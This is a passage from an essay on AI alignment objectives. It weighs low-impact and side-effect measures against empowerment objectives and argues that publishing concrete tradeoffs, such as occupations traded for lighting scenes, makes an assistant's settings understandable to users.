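An obvious objection, which Krakovna also raised, is that a designer who needs human preferences anyway might as well teach the AI human values in general. Krakovna was unsure about this, but thought a separate term for low impact could make the AI's objective easier to interpret. Krakovna also described work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", because a general rule about what to avoid may be easier to specify than everything people want.

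A defender of empowerment can make the same reply. For one person, Heitzig and Potham's objective needs six numbers: γₕ, γᵣ, z, c, ρ and the strictness of maximisation. An empowerment measure requires only a rough judgment of how much a choice of occupation counts compared with a choice of lighting, whereas a full theory of human values would have to settle whether nursing is better than electrical work, and for whom. A rough judgment can be enough to rank two options. The threshold found earlier was two scenes per occupation, so people who count an occupation as worth five scenes and people who count it as worth fifty can agree that the three-month course ranks above the panel.

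This reply is strong for the six numbers but weaker for the goal family, which could have thousands of entries, and for a state grouping that a neural network has learned. A user wouldn't learn much from a network's published features about the judgments in them.

It would help more to publish what the settings imply, such as "this assistant would give up your choice of eight occupations for a choice of sixteen lighting scenes". Many users could object to that, but few could object to "three-month horizon, all actions, every difference counted", because they wouldn't know what it means for them.
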